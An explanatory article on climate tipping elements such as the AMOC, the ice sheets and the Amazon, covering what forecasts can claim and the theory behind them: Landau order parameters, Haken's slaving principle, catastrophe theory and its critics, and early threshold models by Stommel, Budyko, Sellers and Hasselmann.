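# Tipping elements in the climate system: the concept, its origins in order-parameter theory, and its use in forecasting

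## What is a tipping element, and what could a forecast of one say?

A tipping element is a part of the climate system, at least about 1,000 kilometres across, that can switch into a qualitatively different state when a small change in outside conditions takes them past a critical value. The usual candidates are ice sheets, ocean circulations and large forests. The critical value is the element's tipping point, and the switch is a tipping event. In everyday speech, "tipping point" is used for all three, which causes some confusion because whether something can tip, where its threshold lies and when it will tip are separate questions.

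The term "tipping element" dates from 2008, but the ideas behind it are older and come from the physics and mathematics of systems that can rest in more than one state. These ideas offer some hope of prediction, because many such systems change their behaviour in measurable ways before they leave a state.

### Stable states, feedback and forcing

*Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), a guide to the field's vocabulary, uses the example of someone leaning back in a chair. If they lean back a little, the chair drops onto its front legs again. Upright is therefore a stable state, one to which the system returns after a small disturbance. If they lean back too far, the chair falls over, and lying on the floor is also a stable state. Between the two is an unstable state, in which the chair is balanced on its back legs and the slightest nudge decides which way it falls.

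Gravity opposes the lean up to the balance point and increases it beyond that point. A negative feedback is a loop of cause and effect that damps the change that started it, and a positive feedback is one that amplifies the change. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here, and most of the positive feedbacks in this subject are harmful.

Now suppose we hang a bag on the back of the chair and put books into it one at a time. The books are a forcing, an outside influence on the system. The weight of the bag is the control parameter, the slowly changing quantity that moves the system toward or away from its threshold. Each book shifts the balance point closer to upright, so a smaller push will topple the chair. At a certain weight, the tipping point, the balance point meets the upright position, the upright state no longer exists, and the chair falls without a push. The last book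 is no heavier than the others, and taking it out leaves the chair on the floor. The same bag can therefore hang from an upright chair or a fallen one, depending on what happened before. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and because of it, removing a forcing may not reverse its effect.

The Greenland ice sheet behaves in a similar way. Snowfall adds ice, and melting and icebergs remove it. In its stable state, these gains and losses balance and the sheet keeps its size. The forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and the usual control parameter is the global average temperature. Global Tipping Points' *1.2.2.1 Ice sheets* (2023) describes a negative feedback to warming, in which warmer air carries more moisture and drops more snow on the ice. Warming also sets off a positive feedback, in which melting lowers the surface into the warmer air at lower altitudes,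 where it melts faster.

Under modest warming the ice sheet shrinks somewhat and settles at a smaller size. Beyond the tipping point, no nearby size is stable, and the sheet keeps shrinking without further warming until it is much smaller or gone. Lenton and colleagues estimate that its complete loss would eventually raise sea level by around seven metres. The ice would not return even if the temperature fell back to its preindustrial level. Regrowth would need a colder climate, because the present ice sheet is left over from the last ice age.

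Tipping need not be quick. Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, a plain-language account from Germany's Helmholtz research centres, lists ice sheets among the parts of the climate that change over centuries to millennia. The distinguishing feature of a tipping event is that the change sustains itself, and Lenton and colleagues allow for tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible.

A system with a positive feedback is a tipping element only if its amplifying feedbacks can overwhelm the damping ones, so that a change keeps itself going. When Arctic sea ice melts, it uncovers dark water that absorbs more sunlight, which melts more ice. But the ocean loses much of the extra heat in the dark months and new ice forms, so the damping feedbacks are stronger. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025) lists Arctic summer sea ice, with high confidence, as not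 a tipping system.

The bag of books tips the chair because, once the bag is heavy enough, the chair no longer has a stable upright position. Mathematicians call a value of the forcing at which a stable state appears, disappears or loses its stability a bifurcation, so this is bifurcation-induced tipping. In noise-induced tipping, a short disturbance pushes the system past its threshold, as when a hard shove topples a chair whose bag is still light. In the climate, these disturbances come from weather. A single very hot summer might melt enough of Greenland to carry the ice past its threshold when an ordinary summer would not have done so. In rate-induced tipping, the forcing changes too fast for the system's damping feedbacks to keep up. A sitter who leans forward to compensate can stay upright if the books are added one by one, but falls if the full load is added at once.

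### The main candidates

Four elements come up in almost every assessment, and *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives them as its leading examples. Each has its own positive feedback.

- The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water northward through the Atlantic, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Older papers call it the thermohaline circulation. Salty water is denser and sinks more readily, and the circulation itself brings the salt north. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern surface water freshens, less of it sinks, and the flow weakens again. This is the salt-advection feedback.
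- The Greenland ice sheet melts faster as its surface sinks into warmer air, the melt-elevation feedback.
- The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on a bed that lies mostly below sea level and deepens inland. Ice flows out to sea across the grounding line, where the sheet lifts off its bed and starts to float, and it flows out faster where the ice there is thicker. If warm seawater pushes that line back into the deeper basin, the ice at the line is thicker, more of it escapes, and the line retreats further.
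- The Amazon rainforest makes part of its own rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it as vapour, which winds carry onward and which falls again on forest downwind. Fewer trees mean less rain, and less rain kills more trees, until savanna or some other open vegetation takes over.

Some of these elements have control parameters besides warming. Clearing the Amazon pushes the forest toward its threshold directly, and fresh water from any source pushes the AMOC toward its own. The elements also affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland freshens the North Atlantic, which weakens the AMOC, and a weaker AMOC carries less heat north, which helps preserve Greenland's ice.

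Many lists also include warm-water coral reefs, frozen northern soils and mountain glaciers. Researchers have not agreed on a total. As Helmholtz Klima explains, they differ on whether a change has to be abrupt, or irreversible, to count as tipping.

### Five things a forecast could state

A forecaster of a tipping element could make any of five claims: that a threshold exists, how much warming it takes to reach it, that the system is moving toward it, when the system will cross it, and what state will follow. These claims need different evidence, and strong evidence for one often gives little support to the next.

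To claim that a threshold exists, a forecaster needs evidence of a feedback strong enough to sustain a change, and preferably also traces of past switches and models in which the switch occurs. *Tipping points in ocean and atmosphere circulations* (Loriani, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) grades confidence that ocean currents and monsoons can tip. The paper distinguishes this from confidence that they will tip, which depends on how far people push each system and where its threshold lies. Both are very uncertain.

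Policymakers most want to know how much warming it would take to reach a threshold. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, compare a threshold in degrees to the river level at which a town floods, but judge so simple a method impractical for tipping events triggered by greenhouse gases. One problem is that chance fluctuations can tip a system somewhat earlier or later, which is why many researchers prefer to speak of "critical ranges", according to Helmholtz Klima.

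Degrees of warming may also be the wrong scale. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) point out that higher temperatures directly destabilise ice sheets, whereas the AMOC loses stability through changes in salt, which can happen for reasons other than global warming. They add that the AMOC's fate depends on how fast the forcing rises. If they are right, two degrees of warming could be safe or unsafe depending on how quickly the world reached it, and no single temperature threshold would be enough.

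A forecaster can claim that a system is moving toward its threshold without knowing where the threshold is. But the claim assumes that a threshold exists. A system with no alternative state can also become more variable or slower to settle, and a forecaster who has assumed a threshold will mistake this for movement toward one. Even when there is a threshold, movement toward it can stop or reverse if the forcing does.

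Forecasting when the system will cross its threshold is much harder. It requires knowing the distance to the threshold, the speed of approach and the future forcing, which for warming depends on emissions that nobody has yet decided on. "When" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the date of crossing or the date of visible collapse, and an ice sheet may pass its tipping point generations before the loss becomes obvious.

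Du Plessis and colleagues add a condition that much of the earlier discussion neglected, which is that a prediction must have a time limit to be testable. If a forecaster says that a circulation will collapse at some unspecified time, no observation can ever prove the forecast wrong. They therefore want every warning to cover a fixed window, such as the next 20 to 50 years for the AMOC. Without one, nobody can count the missed events and false alarms or weigh the harm each would do.

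For people living near a tipping element, the most important question is what state it will tip into, but this gets less attention than when it will tip. A tipped chair can only end up on the floor, whereas a climate element may have several states it could settle in. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) gives the example of Greenland, where ice-sheet models have stable states with only the northern or only the southern ice gone, as well as states with the ice sheet intact or entirely gone. Water in the AMOC might likewise stop sinking in one part of the far North Atlantic and continue sinking in another. A complete collapse would cool western and northern Europe severely, by up to 10 °C according to Loriani and colleagues, and a forecast only that "something will tip" would not tell Europeans whether to expect that cooling.

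### Two routes to a forecast

One way to obtain such statements is to simulate the physics. A climate model divides the ocean and atmosphere into cells and computes how heat, water and salt move between them. The modeller raises the greenhouse gases, or adds fresh water to the model's North Atlantic, and watches whether the circulation collapses. In principle, a simulation can supply all five statements, including the one about the state that follows, because it keeps running past the threshold. The modeller can also compare different futures.

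Loriani and colleagues note that a climate model can show tipping only if it captures the feedback responsible, and that the grid cells of current models are too large to represent narrow currents and eddies well. Errors in where these models place the ocean's salt may also make their AMOC too stable. Tracing hysteresis properly requires runs long enough for the deep ocean to settle, which take so much computing time that modellers usually use coarser grids. Du Plessis and colleagues observe that if a team can do only one run, it cannot tell how much of the result was due to chance.

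The other route leaves most of the physics aside and analyses the statistics of the system's fluctuations. A chair with a heavy bag on its back is closer to tipping over, and it rocks forward again more slowly when pushed. Weather disturbs oceans, ice and forests all the time, so a long record of their fluctuations should show whether they are recovering more slowly than they used to. Researchers call the statistical traces of this slowing early-warning signals.

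This kind of forecasting is appealing because it doesn't require a realistic model. Lohmann describes the case for it as combining physical arguments that tipping points should exist with mathematical arguments that they can be predicted, even where accurate simulation isn't possible.

Slowing recovery directly supports only the claim that a system is moving toward a threshold. Predicting when the system will cross it requires the further assumption that the trend will continue. Slowing recovery does not show what state will follow, because it occurs before a minor rearrangement as well as before a total collapse. The method works best when the forcing changes slowly compared with the system, which is doubtful for the deep ocean under present emissions. It also needs long records, but instruments have measured the strength of the AMOC directly only since 2004, so researchers who want a century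 of data have to use proxies such as sea surface temperature.

Neither route can be tested the way weather forecasting is, by checking thousands of predictions against what happened. Nobody has observed a collapse of the AMOC or the loss of a whole ice sheet with modern instruments, and the traces of earlier events in ice and sediment are patchy and hard to date. Lohmann calls the task a "zero-shot" prediction problem and concludes that the theory would have to be very strong to make up for the lack of past cases to test it on.

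Combining the routes helps, but it makes the statistical one less appealing. A modeller can find out which quantities fluctuate more before a simulated collapse, then look for the same change in observations. But a researcher who starts from observations and finds a signal needs a detailed model of the system to tell whether it points to a small shift or a large one, and early-warning signals were supposed to make such a model unnecessary.

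## What is an order parameter, and how does it reduce a complex system to one equation?

An order parameter is a quantity, or a small set of quantities, that describes the state of a system with very many parts. The standard example is the magnetisation of a piece of iron. Each iron atom acts as a tiny magnet. Above about 770 °C, heat keeps the atoms pointing in random directions, so their effects cancel. Below that critical temperature, neighbouring atoms line up and the whole piece can become magnetic. Its magnetisation, m, is zero when the atoms point at random, positive when most point up and negative when most point down.

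Calculating m from the atoms normally requires finding the quantum states of the crystal, which takes a long numerical calculation, as TU Graz's *Landau theory of second order phase transitions* explains. In 1937 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau found a way to avoid this. A system at constant temperature settles into the state where its free energy is lowest. Close to the critical temperature m is small, so Landau wrote the free energy as the first few terms of a power series in m, without modelling the atoms.

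### Landau's potential and the recovery rate

With an outside magnetic field h, the series is

V(m) = a m²/2 + b m⁴/4 − h m

The coefficient b is a positive constant, while a is positive above the critical temperature, zero at it and negative below it. Without a field, up and down are equivalent, so V must have the same value for m and −m, which rules out odd powers of m. The field favours one direction and adds the last term.

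It helps to picture V as a landscape and the state of the magnet as a ball in it. If a is positive and there is no field, the landscape has a single valley at m = 0. If a is negative, the middle rises into a hill, with a valley on either side at m = ±√(|a|/b). The ball rolls downhill at a speed proportional to the slope:

dm/dt = −dV/dm = −a m − b m³ + h

Suppose a disturbance moves the ball a small distance u away from the bottom of a valley at m\*. The slope there is proportional to u, so du/dt = −αu, where α is the curvature of the valley:

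α = a + 3b m\*²

The displacement shrinks as e^(−αt), so α is the recovery rate. Above the critical temperature, m\* is zero and α = a. Below it, m\*² = |a|/b and α = 2|a|. Both rates fall to zero as a does. If a falls from 1 to 0.01, the magnet takes a hundred times as long to recover from the same push. At the critical point itself, the valley floor is flat and only the cubic term remains, so a displacement shrinks roughly as 1/√(2bt), which is slower than any exponential decay. This slowing of recovery near the critical point is called critical slowing down, and it also changes the statistics of the magnet's fluctuations.

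In Landau's theory, the magnetisation grows continuously from zero, in proportion to √|a|, as the iron cools through the critical temperature. The lecture notes *Phase transitions* point out that this picture is qualitatively right but the exponent is wrong. In real magnets it is nearer one third than one half. The discrepancy arises because Landau's series treats the magnet as uniform, whereas patches of aligned atoms of all sizes form and disappear near the critical point. So even for magnets, the system Landau devised it for, the theory predicts the kind of change better than its exact course.

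Landau's theory starts from experimental evidence that a given system has a phase transition. It is not meant to establish that the transition exists, as Tolédano (2006) stresses in *Basic ideas of Landau's theory of phase transitions*.

### From a continuous change to a jump

The field can change instead of the temperature. Suppose the iron stays below its critical temperature, so that a is negative, and the ball starts in the right-hand valley, where m is positive, with no field. As h slowly becomes negative, the landscape tilts to the left and the right-hand valley becomes shallower.

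The ball can rest wherever the slope is zero, which means wherever h = b m³ − |a| m. For a weak field this equation has three solutions, the two valleys and the hilltop between them. The number changes where the curve of h against m turns round, at 3b m² = |a|, or m = ±√(|a|/3b). Putting this value back into the equation gives the field at the turning points:

|h| = 2|a|^(3/2) / (3√(3b))

The system has two stable states when the field is weaker than this and only one when it is stronger. At the threshold, the shrinking valley meets the hilltop and both vanish, which is a fold bifurcation. The curvature there, 3b m² − |a|, is zero, so the recovery rate again goes to zero.

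With a = −1 and b = 1, the threshold is |h| = 0.385. As the field goes from zero to −0.385, the magnetisation falls from 1 to 0.58. Then the valley disappears, and the magnetisation drops to −1.15 with no further change in the field. Returning the field to zero does not undo the drop, an effect called hysteresis, because the ball now sits in the left-hand valley, which lasts until h reaches +0.385. The recovery rate is 2 at the start, 0.92 three quarters of the way to the threshold and 0.56 nine tenths of the way. It reaches zero at the threshold, so more than a quarter of the initial rate is lost in the last tenth of the way.

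Physicists call the jump a first-order transition and the continuous change a second-order one. The names refer to derivatives of the energy. According to TU Delft's *Second order phase transitions*, the first derivatives jump in a first-order transition, while in a second-order one they are continuous and the second derivatives jump. Magnetisation is a first derivative, the rate at which the energy changes with the field.

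A real magnet usually flips before it reaches the fold. As soon as h is negative, the left-hand valley is deeper, and thermal fluctuations can push a small region of the iron over the hill. The reversed region then spreads. The fold is therefore the latest point at which a slowly changing system can jump. How much earlier it jumps depends on the size of the fluctuations and the height of the hill, which are both hard to determine for a climate element.

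The jump is the more useful model for tipping elements, because the continuous transition depends on an exact symmetry between up and down. If a weak field h stays on while the iron cools, the magnetisation grows smoothly and the recovery rate never reaches zero. The rate falls to a minimum of 6b(h/4b)^(2/3), which is 0.11 for b = 1 and h = 0.01, and then rises again. An ice sheet or an ocean current has no such symmetry, so researchers generally expect it to lose its stable state at a fold. In the weak-field case, a system's recovery can slow greatly and then speed up again without the system passing a threshold.

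### How the fast variables follow the slow ones

Landau's theory describes matter in thermal equilibrium. A laser or an ocean current is not in equilibrium, because energy constantly flows through it, and it may not have a free energy to minimise. The German physicist Hermann Haken worked out how an order parameter can arise in such systems and called the subject synergetics, from the Greek for "working together".

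Haken's main example was the laser, in which a pump feeds energy to a large number of atoms. Under weak pumping, the atoms emit separate, random trains of light waves, as they would in a lamp (Haken, 1980, *Synergetics*). Above a critical pump strength, a single ordered wave replaces them. The pump strength is the control parameter and the field of the wave is the order parameter. The atoms produce the wave, and the wave makes them emit in step, so a physicist can work out the atoms' average behavior from the wave's strength alone. Haken called this relationship slaving.

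It works because of a difference in time scales. Sedehi, Serra and Vassallo illustrate it with one damped variable that an outside force disturbs:

dx/dt = −c x + F(t)

In general, the value of x depends on the whole history of the force. Suppose the force fades slowly, as F = k e^(−dt), and x starts at zero. The solution is x = k(e^(−dt) − e^(−ct))/(c − d). If the damping rate c is a hundred times the fading rate d, the second exponential soon becomes negligible and x stays within about one per cent of F/c, so the present force is enough to determine the present x closely.

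The same step works when the two variables influence each other. Take the pair

dx/dt = a x − x y

dy/dt = −γ y + x²

Here x grows at the rate a, y holds that growth back, and y would decay at the rate γ if x were zero. In this example a positive a makes x = 0 unstable, so the sign of a is the reverse of the magnet's. If γ is much larger than a, y reaches its balance, where γy = x², before x has changed much. We can therefore put y = x²/γ into the first equation:

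dx/dt = a x − x³/γ

This is Landau's equation without a field, with −a in place of a and 1/γ in place of b. The variable y still exists, but x determines its value. The only resting state is x = 0 when a is negative, while x settles at +√(aγ) or −√(aγ) when a is positive.

The pair is simple enough to check how much the shortcut costs. It gives exactly the right resting states. For positive a, the single equation gives a recovery rate of 2a, and the slower of the two true rates is

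(γ − √(γ² − 8aγ))/2

With a = 1 and γ = 100, the true value is 2.04, so the error is small. With γ = 10, the true value is 2.76, and the single equation is off by more than a quarter. When γ is less than 8a, the expression under the root is negative, and the pair oscillates as it settles. An equation with one variable cannot oscillate, so the reduction gets both the speed and the kind of behaviour wrong.

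Wunderlin and Haken (1981), in *Generalized Ginzburg-Landau Equations, Slaving Principle and Center Manifold Theorem*, set out the procedure for any number of variables. They start from a steady state and split small disturbances into modes, patterns that each grow or decay at their own rate. Near an instability, a few modes last a long time and many die out quickly. The amplitudes of the long-lived modes are the order parameters. They then express the short-lived modes as a power series in the current values of the order parameters. The first term leads to an equation of Landau's type, and the later terms correct for changes in the long-lived modes while the short-lived ones adjust.

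Reducing a system to one equation requires a clear gap between its slow and fast rates, and the system must be close to the instability. Approaching the instability widens the gap, because one recovery rate goes to zero while the others stay roughly the same. Far from the instability, there may be no variable slow enough to represent the rest.

The centre manifold theorem supports this procedure. It guarantees that the fast modes can depend on the slow ones in this way near the critical point, though possibly only very close to it. Wunderlin and Haken also had to leave out random fluctuations to get an exact relation. That omission matters for forecasts that rely on fluctuations, and Haken's book chapter *Nonlinear Equations. The Slaving Principle* extends the method to equations with random terms.

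For a climate element, the gap between slow and fast variables is the harder condition to confirm. The deep ocean adjusts over centuries whether or not a threshold is near, so an ocean circulation may have several slow variables, and a model with a single order parameter may miss some of its behaviour. Haken notes that even a few order parameters can interact chaotically, so that tiny initial differences lead to quite different outcomes.

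Haken thought the scheme applied very widely, and the 1980 article gives examples from cloud formation, chemical reactions, the formation of public opinion and the history of industrial societies. Haken acknowledged that a statement covering more cases has less content. Because very different systems behave alike near an instability, an observer cannot infer a unique mechanism from the behaviour. A climatologist who finds that a current is recovering more slowly has learned something about its stability, but cannot tell from that alone whether salt, heat or wind is responsible.

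### Catastrophe theory and its critics

While Haken was developing synergetics, proponents of catastrophe theory were making similar claims with less physics behind them. The French mathematician René Thom founded the theory, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named it and did much to publicize it. "Catastrophe" here means any sudden change caused by a smooth change in conditions.

Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, traces the theory to Henri Poincaré's work on bifurcations and to a result that Hassler Whitney published in 1955. Whitney studied the singularities of smooth mappings from one plane to another, which are the places where the mapping folds over or pinches. He showed that only two kinds, the fold and the cusp, survive a slight change to the mapping. Thom extended the list to systems that move downhill on a potential.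 If such a system has no more than four control parameters, its typical singularities take only seven forms, and with one control parameter the fold is the only form.

Landau's V(m) is the cusp, with control parameters a and h. The threshold formula above gives two curves in the plane of a and h, which meet in a sharp point at a = 0 and h = 0. The system has two stable states between the curves and one outside them. Thom's result implies that any system, not just iron, with a potential, two controls and a threshold of this kind has the same picture near the corresponding point, up to a smooth distortion of the axes.

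This appealed strongly to people whose subjects had no reliable equations. A researcher could recognise a cusp from signs such as sudden jumps, hysteresis and two common states with a rare one between them, and then reason about the system without knowing how it worked. Zeeman modelled stock market crashes this way, using as controls the demand from investors who follow price trends and the demand from those who judge what a share is worth. Another model concerned disturbances at Gartree Prison in England in 1972. Its controls were "alienation", which Zeeman measured by adding up punishments and segregations, and "tension", the sum of sickness reports, applications to the governor and welfare visits.

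In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applications of catastrophe theory, and the science journalist Gina Kolata reported the dispute that year. By Rosser's account, they objected that most of the models were purely qualitative, that the quantitative ones measured arbitrary things with poor statistics, and that the systems rarely met the theory's mathematical conditions. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) used a model of war as their example and concluded that such models only restate that discontinuities exist. Applications dwindled through the 1980s. Thom, who had always valued the theory more as a way of understanding than as a tool, conceded that the criticism of its practical value was essentially right.

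Some of the attack was unfair. Zahler and Sussmann called the stock market model unscientific because some of its investors did not have rational expectations. As Rosser points out, economists now routinely build models with such investors. The critics accepted that catastrophe theory could work in physics and engineering, for example in the mechanics of structures, where a modeller can derive the potential from known laws. Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, defended the theory on philosophical grounds but granted that its practical results were limited.

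Several of the objections apply to any theory based on generic thresholds, including the theory of tipping elements. Thom's classification describes the form a threshold takes if a system has one, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system does. Tolédano notes the same gap in Landau's theory. For a climate element, the reason has to come from the physics of its feedbacks. Climate scientists are much better placed to find it than Zeeman was with the prison, because salt, heat and ice obey conservation laws, and researchers can measure a flow of fresh water without inventing a scale for it.

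Sussmann and Zahler also argued that a surface can be found to fit any set of data points, so a fit over a small region can never confirm the shape of the whole. Rosser replies that this would rule out testing any nonlinear statistical model. That is partly fair, but the problem is serious for tipping elements because their records mostly come from one state. In the example above, the magnet has a recovery rate of 2 at m = 1. The landscape V = (m − 1)² has the same recovery rate there, but only one valley and no threshold. Small fluctuations around m = 1 therefore look the same in both. Observations over a range of forcing can help distinguish them, since only the magnet's valley becomes shallower as the field changes, but a long extrapolation still relies on the assumed shape.

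Most systems with many variables have no potential, which severely limited the proper uses of catastrophe theory. A system with a single variable always has one, because V is then minus the integral of the rate of change with respect to that variable. If a complex system can legitimately be reduced to one order parameter, the reduced system therefore has a potential. Whether the reduction is legitimate depends on whether the order parameter changes much more slowly than the other variables.

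The comparison with catastrophe theory is also most uncomfortable on time scales. Catastrophe theory assumes that the state settles quickly while the controls change slowly, and critics objected that many applications used time as a control. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra warn that tipping theory could fall out of favor as catastrophe theory did unless researchers make clear what they mean by tipping. They criticize existing definitions for, among other things, relying on bifurcations, although human-made warming is not slow compared with the systems it acts on. A bifurcation describes states in which the system has had time to settle. An ice sheet or an ocean circulation under fast warming lags behind those states, so the forcing may pass the threshold and the system may still recover if the forcing falls back in time. In rate-induced tipping, the system tips even though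 the forcing never reaches the bifurcation.

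## How did thresholds and alternative states enter climate science?

The American oceanographer Henry Stommel presented the first ocean model with two stable states in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (1961), before synergetics or catastrophe theory had been named. The model uses only heat, salt and the density of water.

### Stommel's two boxes

Stommel began with a well-stirred vessel of water with porous walls. Heat and, more slowly, salt pass through the walls from surroundings of fixed temperature and salinity. Stommel then connected two such vessels, one with warm, salty surroundings like the tropics and one with cold, fresh surroundings like the polar seas. Cold and salt both make water denser, so the differences in temperature and salinity have opposite effects on the flow. If temperature has the larger effect, dense water runs along the bottom from the cold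 vessel to the warm one, as in the AMOC. If salt has the larger effect, the flow reverses.

The model becomes a single equation if we assume that the temperature difference adjusts so fast that it is constant, which is an example of Haken's slaving. We set its effect on density to 1 and call the opposing effect of the salinity difference s, so that the flow is q = 1 − s. Evaporation from the warm box and rain on the cold one build up s at a constant rate f, the freshwater forcing. (In Stommel's version the walls limit this build-up, but rain falls on the sea however salty it is, so a constant f is closer to the real ocean.) The flow mixes the boxes and reduces s, whichever way it runs:

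ds/dt = f − |q| s

The salinity difference is steady when |1 − s| s = f. With f = 0.16, this happens at three values of s:

| State | s | Flow q | Recovery rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward flow | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Unstable | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Reversed flow | 1.14 | −0.14 | 1.28 |

The middle state, at s = 0.8, is unstable because a small increase in the salinity difference s keeps growing. If s rises by 0.01 there, the flow weakens from 0.20 to 0.19 and removes only 0.154 per unit of time, which is less than the forcing supplies. The salinity difference then grows until the flow reverses, through the salt-advection feedback. In the other state with forward flow, at s = 0.2, the same increase weakens the flow only slightly, to 0.79. Because the water it carries now differs more in salinity, the flow removes 0.166 per unit of time, more than the forcing supplies, and s falls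 back.

The forward flow can remove at most 0.25, which it does at s = 0.5, so the forward state no longer exists if f exceeds 0.25. The forward state's recovery rate is √(1 − 4f), which falls from 1 without forcing to 0.5 at three quarters of the threshold and zero at the threshold. At the threshold, the flow is still half its unforced strength. Just beyond it, the flow reverses and s settles at about 1.21.

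Reducing f below 0.25 does not restore the forward flow, because the reversed state lasts until f returns to 0. As f decreases to 0, the reversed state's recovery rate falls from 1.41 to 1 rather than to zero, because the stable and unstable states meet at a sharp corner in the equation, where q changes sign, and not at a smooth fold. In this model, critical slowing down would precede the collapse but not the restart.

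Stommel's original model keeps temperature as a second variable. In its worked example, salt passes through the walls at one sixth the rate of heat, and there are again two stable flows with an unstable one between them. But the salt-driven flow oscillates as it returns to its steady state, which the single equation does not reproduce. The single equation also cannot be used to estimate how much meltwater a forcing of 0.25 represents, because that depends on how strongly density differences drive the real circulation.

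Stommel ended his 1961 paper by wondering whether the ocean might have other states and jump between them. The oceanographer Jochem Marotzke traces the paper's reception in *Stommel’s 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability* (2026) and finds that it had no scientific precedent and a very slow start. In the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A Journey Through the Reception History of a Key Oceanographic Publication*, he comments that the episode shows "how circuitous the flow of scientific ideas can be".

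### Ice and sunlight

In 1969 Mikhail Budyko, a climatologist in Leningrad, and William Sellers, a meteorologist in Arizona, separately published models of the Earth's heat budget. They divided the planet into bands of latitude and balanced the sunlight each band absorbs against the heat it radiates to space and the heat that winds and currents carry to other bands. Ice reflects much more sunlight than ground or open sea, so cooling that spreads the ice causes further cooling.

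A single band is enough to show the threshold. Suppose, in round numbers, that the planet receives 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates 205 + 2.2T, where T is its average temperature in degrees Celsius. Budyko also used a straight line for the outgoing heat. Suppose too that the planet reflects 30 per cent of the sunlight when T is above 10 °C and 60 per cent when T is below −10 °C, with a steady change in between. The budget then balances at 15 °C, at −31 °C and at about 6 °C. The state at 6 °C is unstable because each degree of warming adds 5.1 watts of absorbed sunlight but only 2.2 watts of outgoing heat.

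If the sunlight weakens by just under 5 per cent, the warm state cools to 10 °C and disappears, and the planet freezes over. The sunlight would then have to rise to about 35 per cent above its present level to thaw the planet.

Budyko found that a reduction in sunlight of only 1.6 per cent would let the ice reach a latitude of about 50 degrees, after which it would spread to the equator without further dimming. Sellers estimated that a reduction of 2 to 5 per cent would start an ice age. These results raised the question of whether the states in such models were stable. In 1976 the mathematician Michael Ghil answered it for a model of Sellers's type, finding three steady climates: one close to the present, a colder one with more ice, and a completely frozen one. Small disturbances die out in the first and third but grow in the second. With about 2 per cent less sunlight, the first two merge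 and vanish, leaving only the frozen one.

Ghil confirmed this with a quantity that has a minimum at each stable climate. It is like Landau's V(m), but it depends on the temperatures at all latitudes instead of the single variable m. This makes the mathematics of the ice-albedo models unusually close to that of phase transitions.

Later work has supported the existence of this threshold more than Budyko's value for it. In 2010 Aiko Voigt and Marotzke reduced the sunlight in a full model of the atmosphere and ocean, and the simulated Earth froze over only when the reduction reached between 6 and 9 per cent, several times Budyko's figure. The feedback produced a threshold in both models, but its position depended on details such as how the atmosphere and ocean move heat, which Budyko had to simplify.

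### Weather as noise

None of these models included weather. In a theory published in 1976, the German oceanographer Klaus Hasselmann, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics, divided the climate system into a fast part, essentially the atmosphere, and a slow part made up of the ocean, ice and vegetation. Earlier models had kept only the average effect of the weather on the slow part. Hasselmann also kept the departures from the average and treated them as random forcing. For a small displacement u of a slow variable, the simplest case is

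du/dt = −αu + random forcing

Without the recovery term, u would wander at random, typically going twice as far in 400 days as in 100. The term keeps u within bounds, but the slow variations are still larger than the fast ones. An ocean can therefore warm or cool for years from accumulated weather alone. Hasselmann compared this to Brownian motion, in which much smaller molecules jostle a particle suspended in a liquid.

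The theory includes the fluctuations that the simplest form of Haken's reduction leaves out, so it allows for noise-induced tipping. In 1978, the German meteorologist Klaus Fraedrich combined random forcing with ice-albedo feedback in a model that describes the planet by one temperature.

In Brussels, the climate scientist Catherine Nicolis and the physicist Grégoire Nicolis worked on the same problem and calculated how long a climate would last before noise tipped it. A formula that the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 for chemical reactions gives the average wait:

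τ = (2π / √(α α_h)) e^(2ΔV/σ²)

Here ΔV is the height of the hill above the valley, α_h is the rate at which a displacement grows at the hilltop, and σ is the strength of the noise, which alone would typically move the system a distance σ√t in time t. In the one-variable version of Stommel's model, the hill above the forward state has a height of (1 − 4f)^(3/2)/6, and α and α_h are equal. With σ = 0.1, the average wait falls fiftyfold, from about 14,000 time units at f = 0.16 to about 280 at f = 0.20, where f is still 20% below its value at the fold.

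The wait is just as sensitive to the noise. At f = 0.16, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.12 cuts the wait by a factor of nine, so a small error in measuring the noise would cause a large error in the forecast.

Catherine Nicolis also studied what happens when the forcing changes steadily, first in a 1988 paper on rising carbon dioxide. Her 2018 paper, *Climatic responses to systematic time variations of parameters*, extended the analysis to several simple models. In one of them, sea ice and ocean temperature begin to oscillate when a feedback parameter b exceeds 1. Small disturbances grow at an average rate of (b − 1)/2, so they shrink when b is below 1. If b starts at 0 and rises slowly, a disturbance shrinks until b reaches 1, then takes just as long to regain its original size, which it does at b = 2. In the simulation, the system stayed in its old state until b was about 2, then began oscillating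 with much larger swings than those that begin at the threshold when b is held fixed.

This result was for a system without noise. In a real system, weather would keep the disturbances from shrinking as far, so the system would leave the old state sooner. The delay should also be shorter at a fold, because the old state disappears there.

### Hysteresis in a three-dimensional ocean

Interest in Stommel's model grew in the 1980s, when climate records showing temperature swings of many degrees within decades made its jumps seem less hypothetical. In 1985 the American geochemist Wallace Broecker and colleagues proposed that the Atlantic circulation had switched between states. Fang and colleagues credit Broecker with a leading part in providing evidence for abrupt climate change, which had been a theoretical idea. In 1986 the oceanographer Frank Bryan found that a three-dimensional ocean model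 could also settle into different circulations under the same forcing.

In 1995 the German oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf traced the hysteresis in a global ocean model coupled to a simplified atmosphere. He changed the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic so slowly that the circulation stayed close to a steady state. The circulation weakened, collapsed once the input passed a critical value, and did not restart when the input returned to that value. Stommel's two-box model behaves the same way, but Rahmstorf's model included continents, currents and many thousands of variables.

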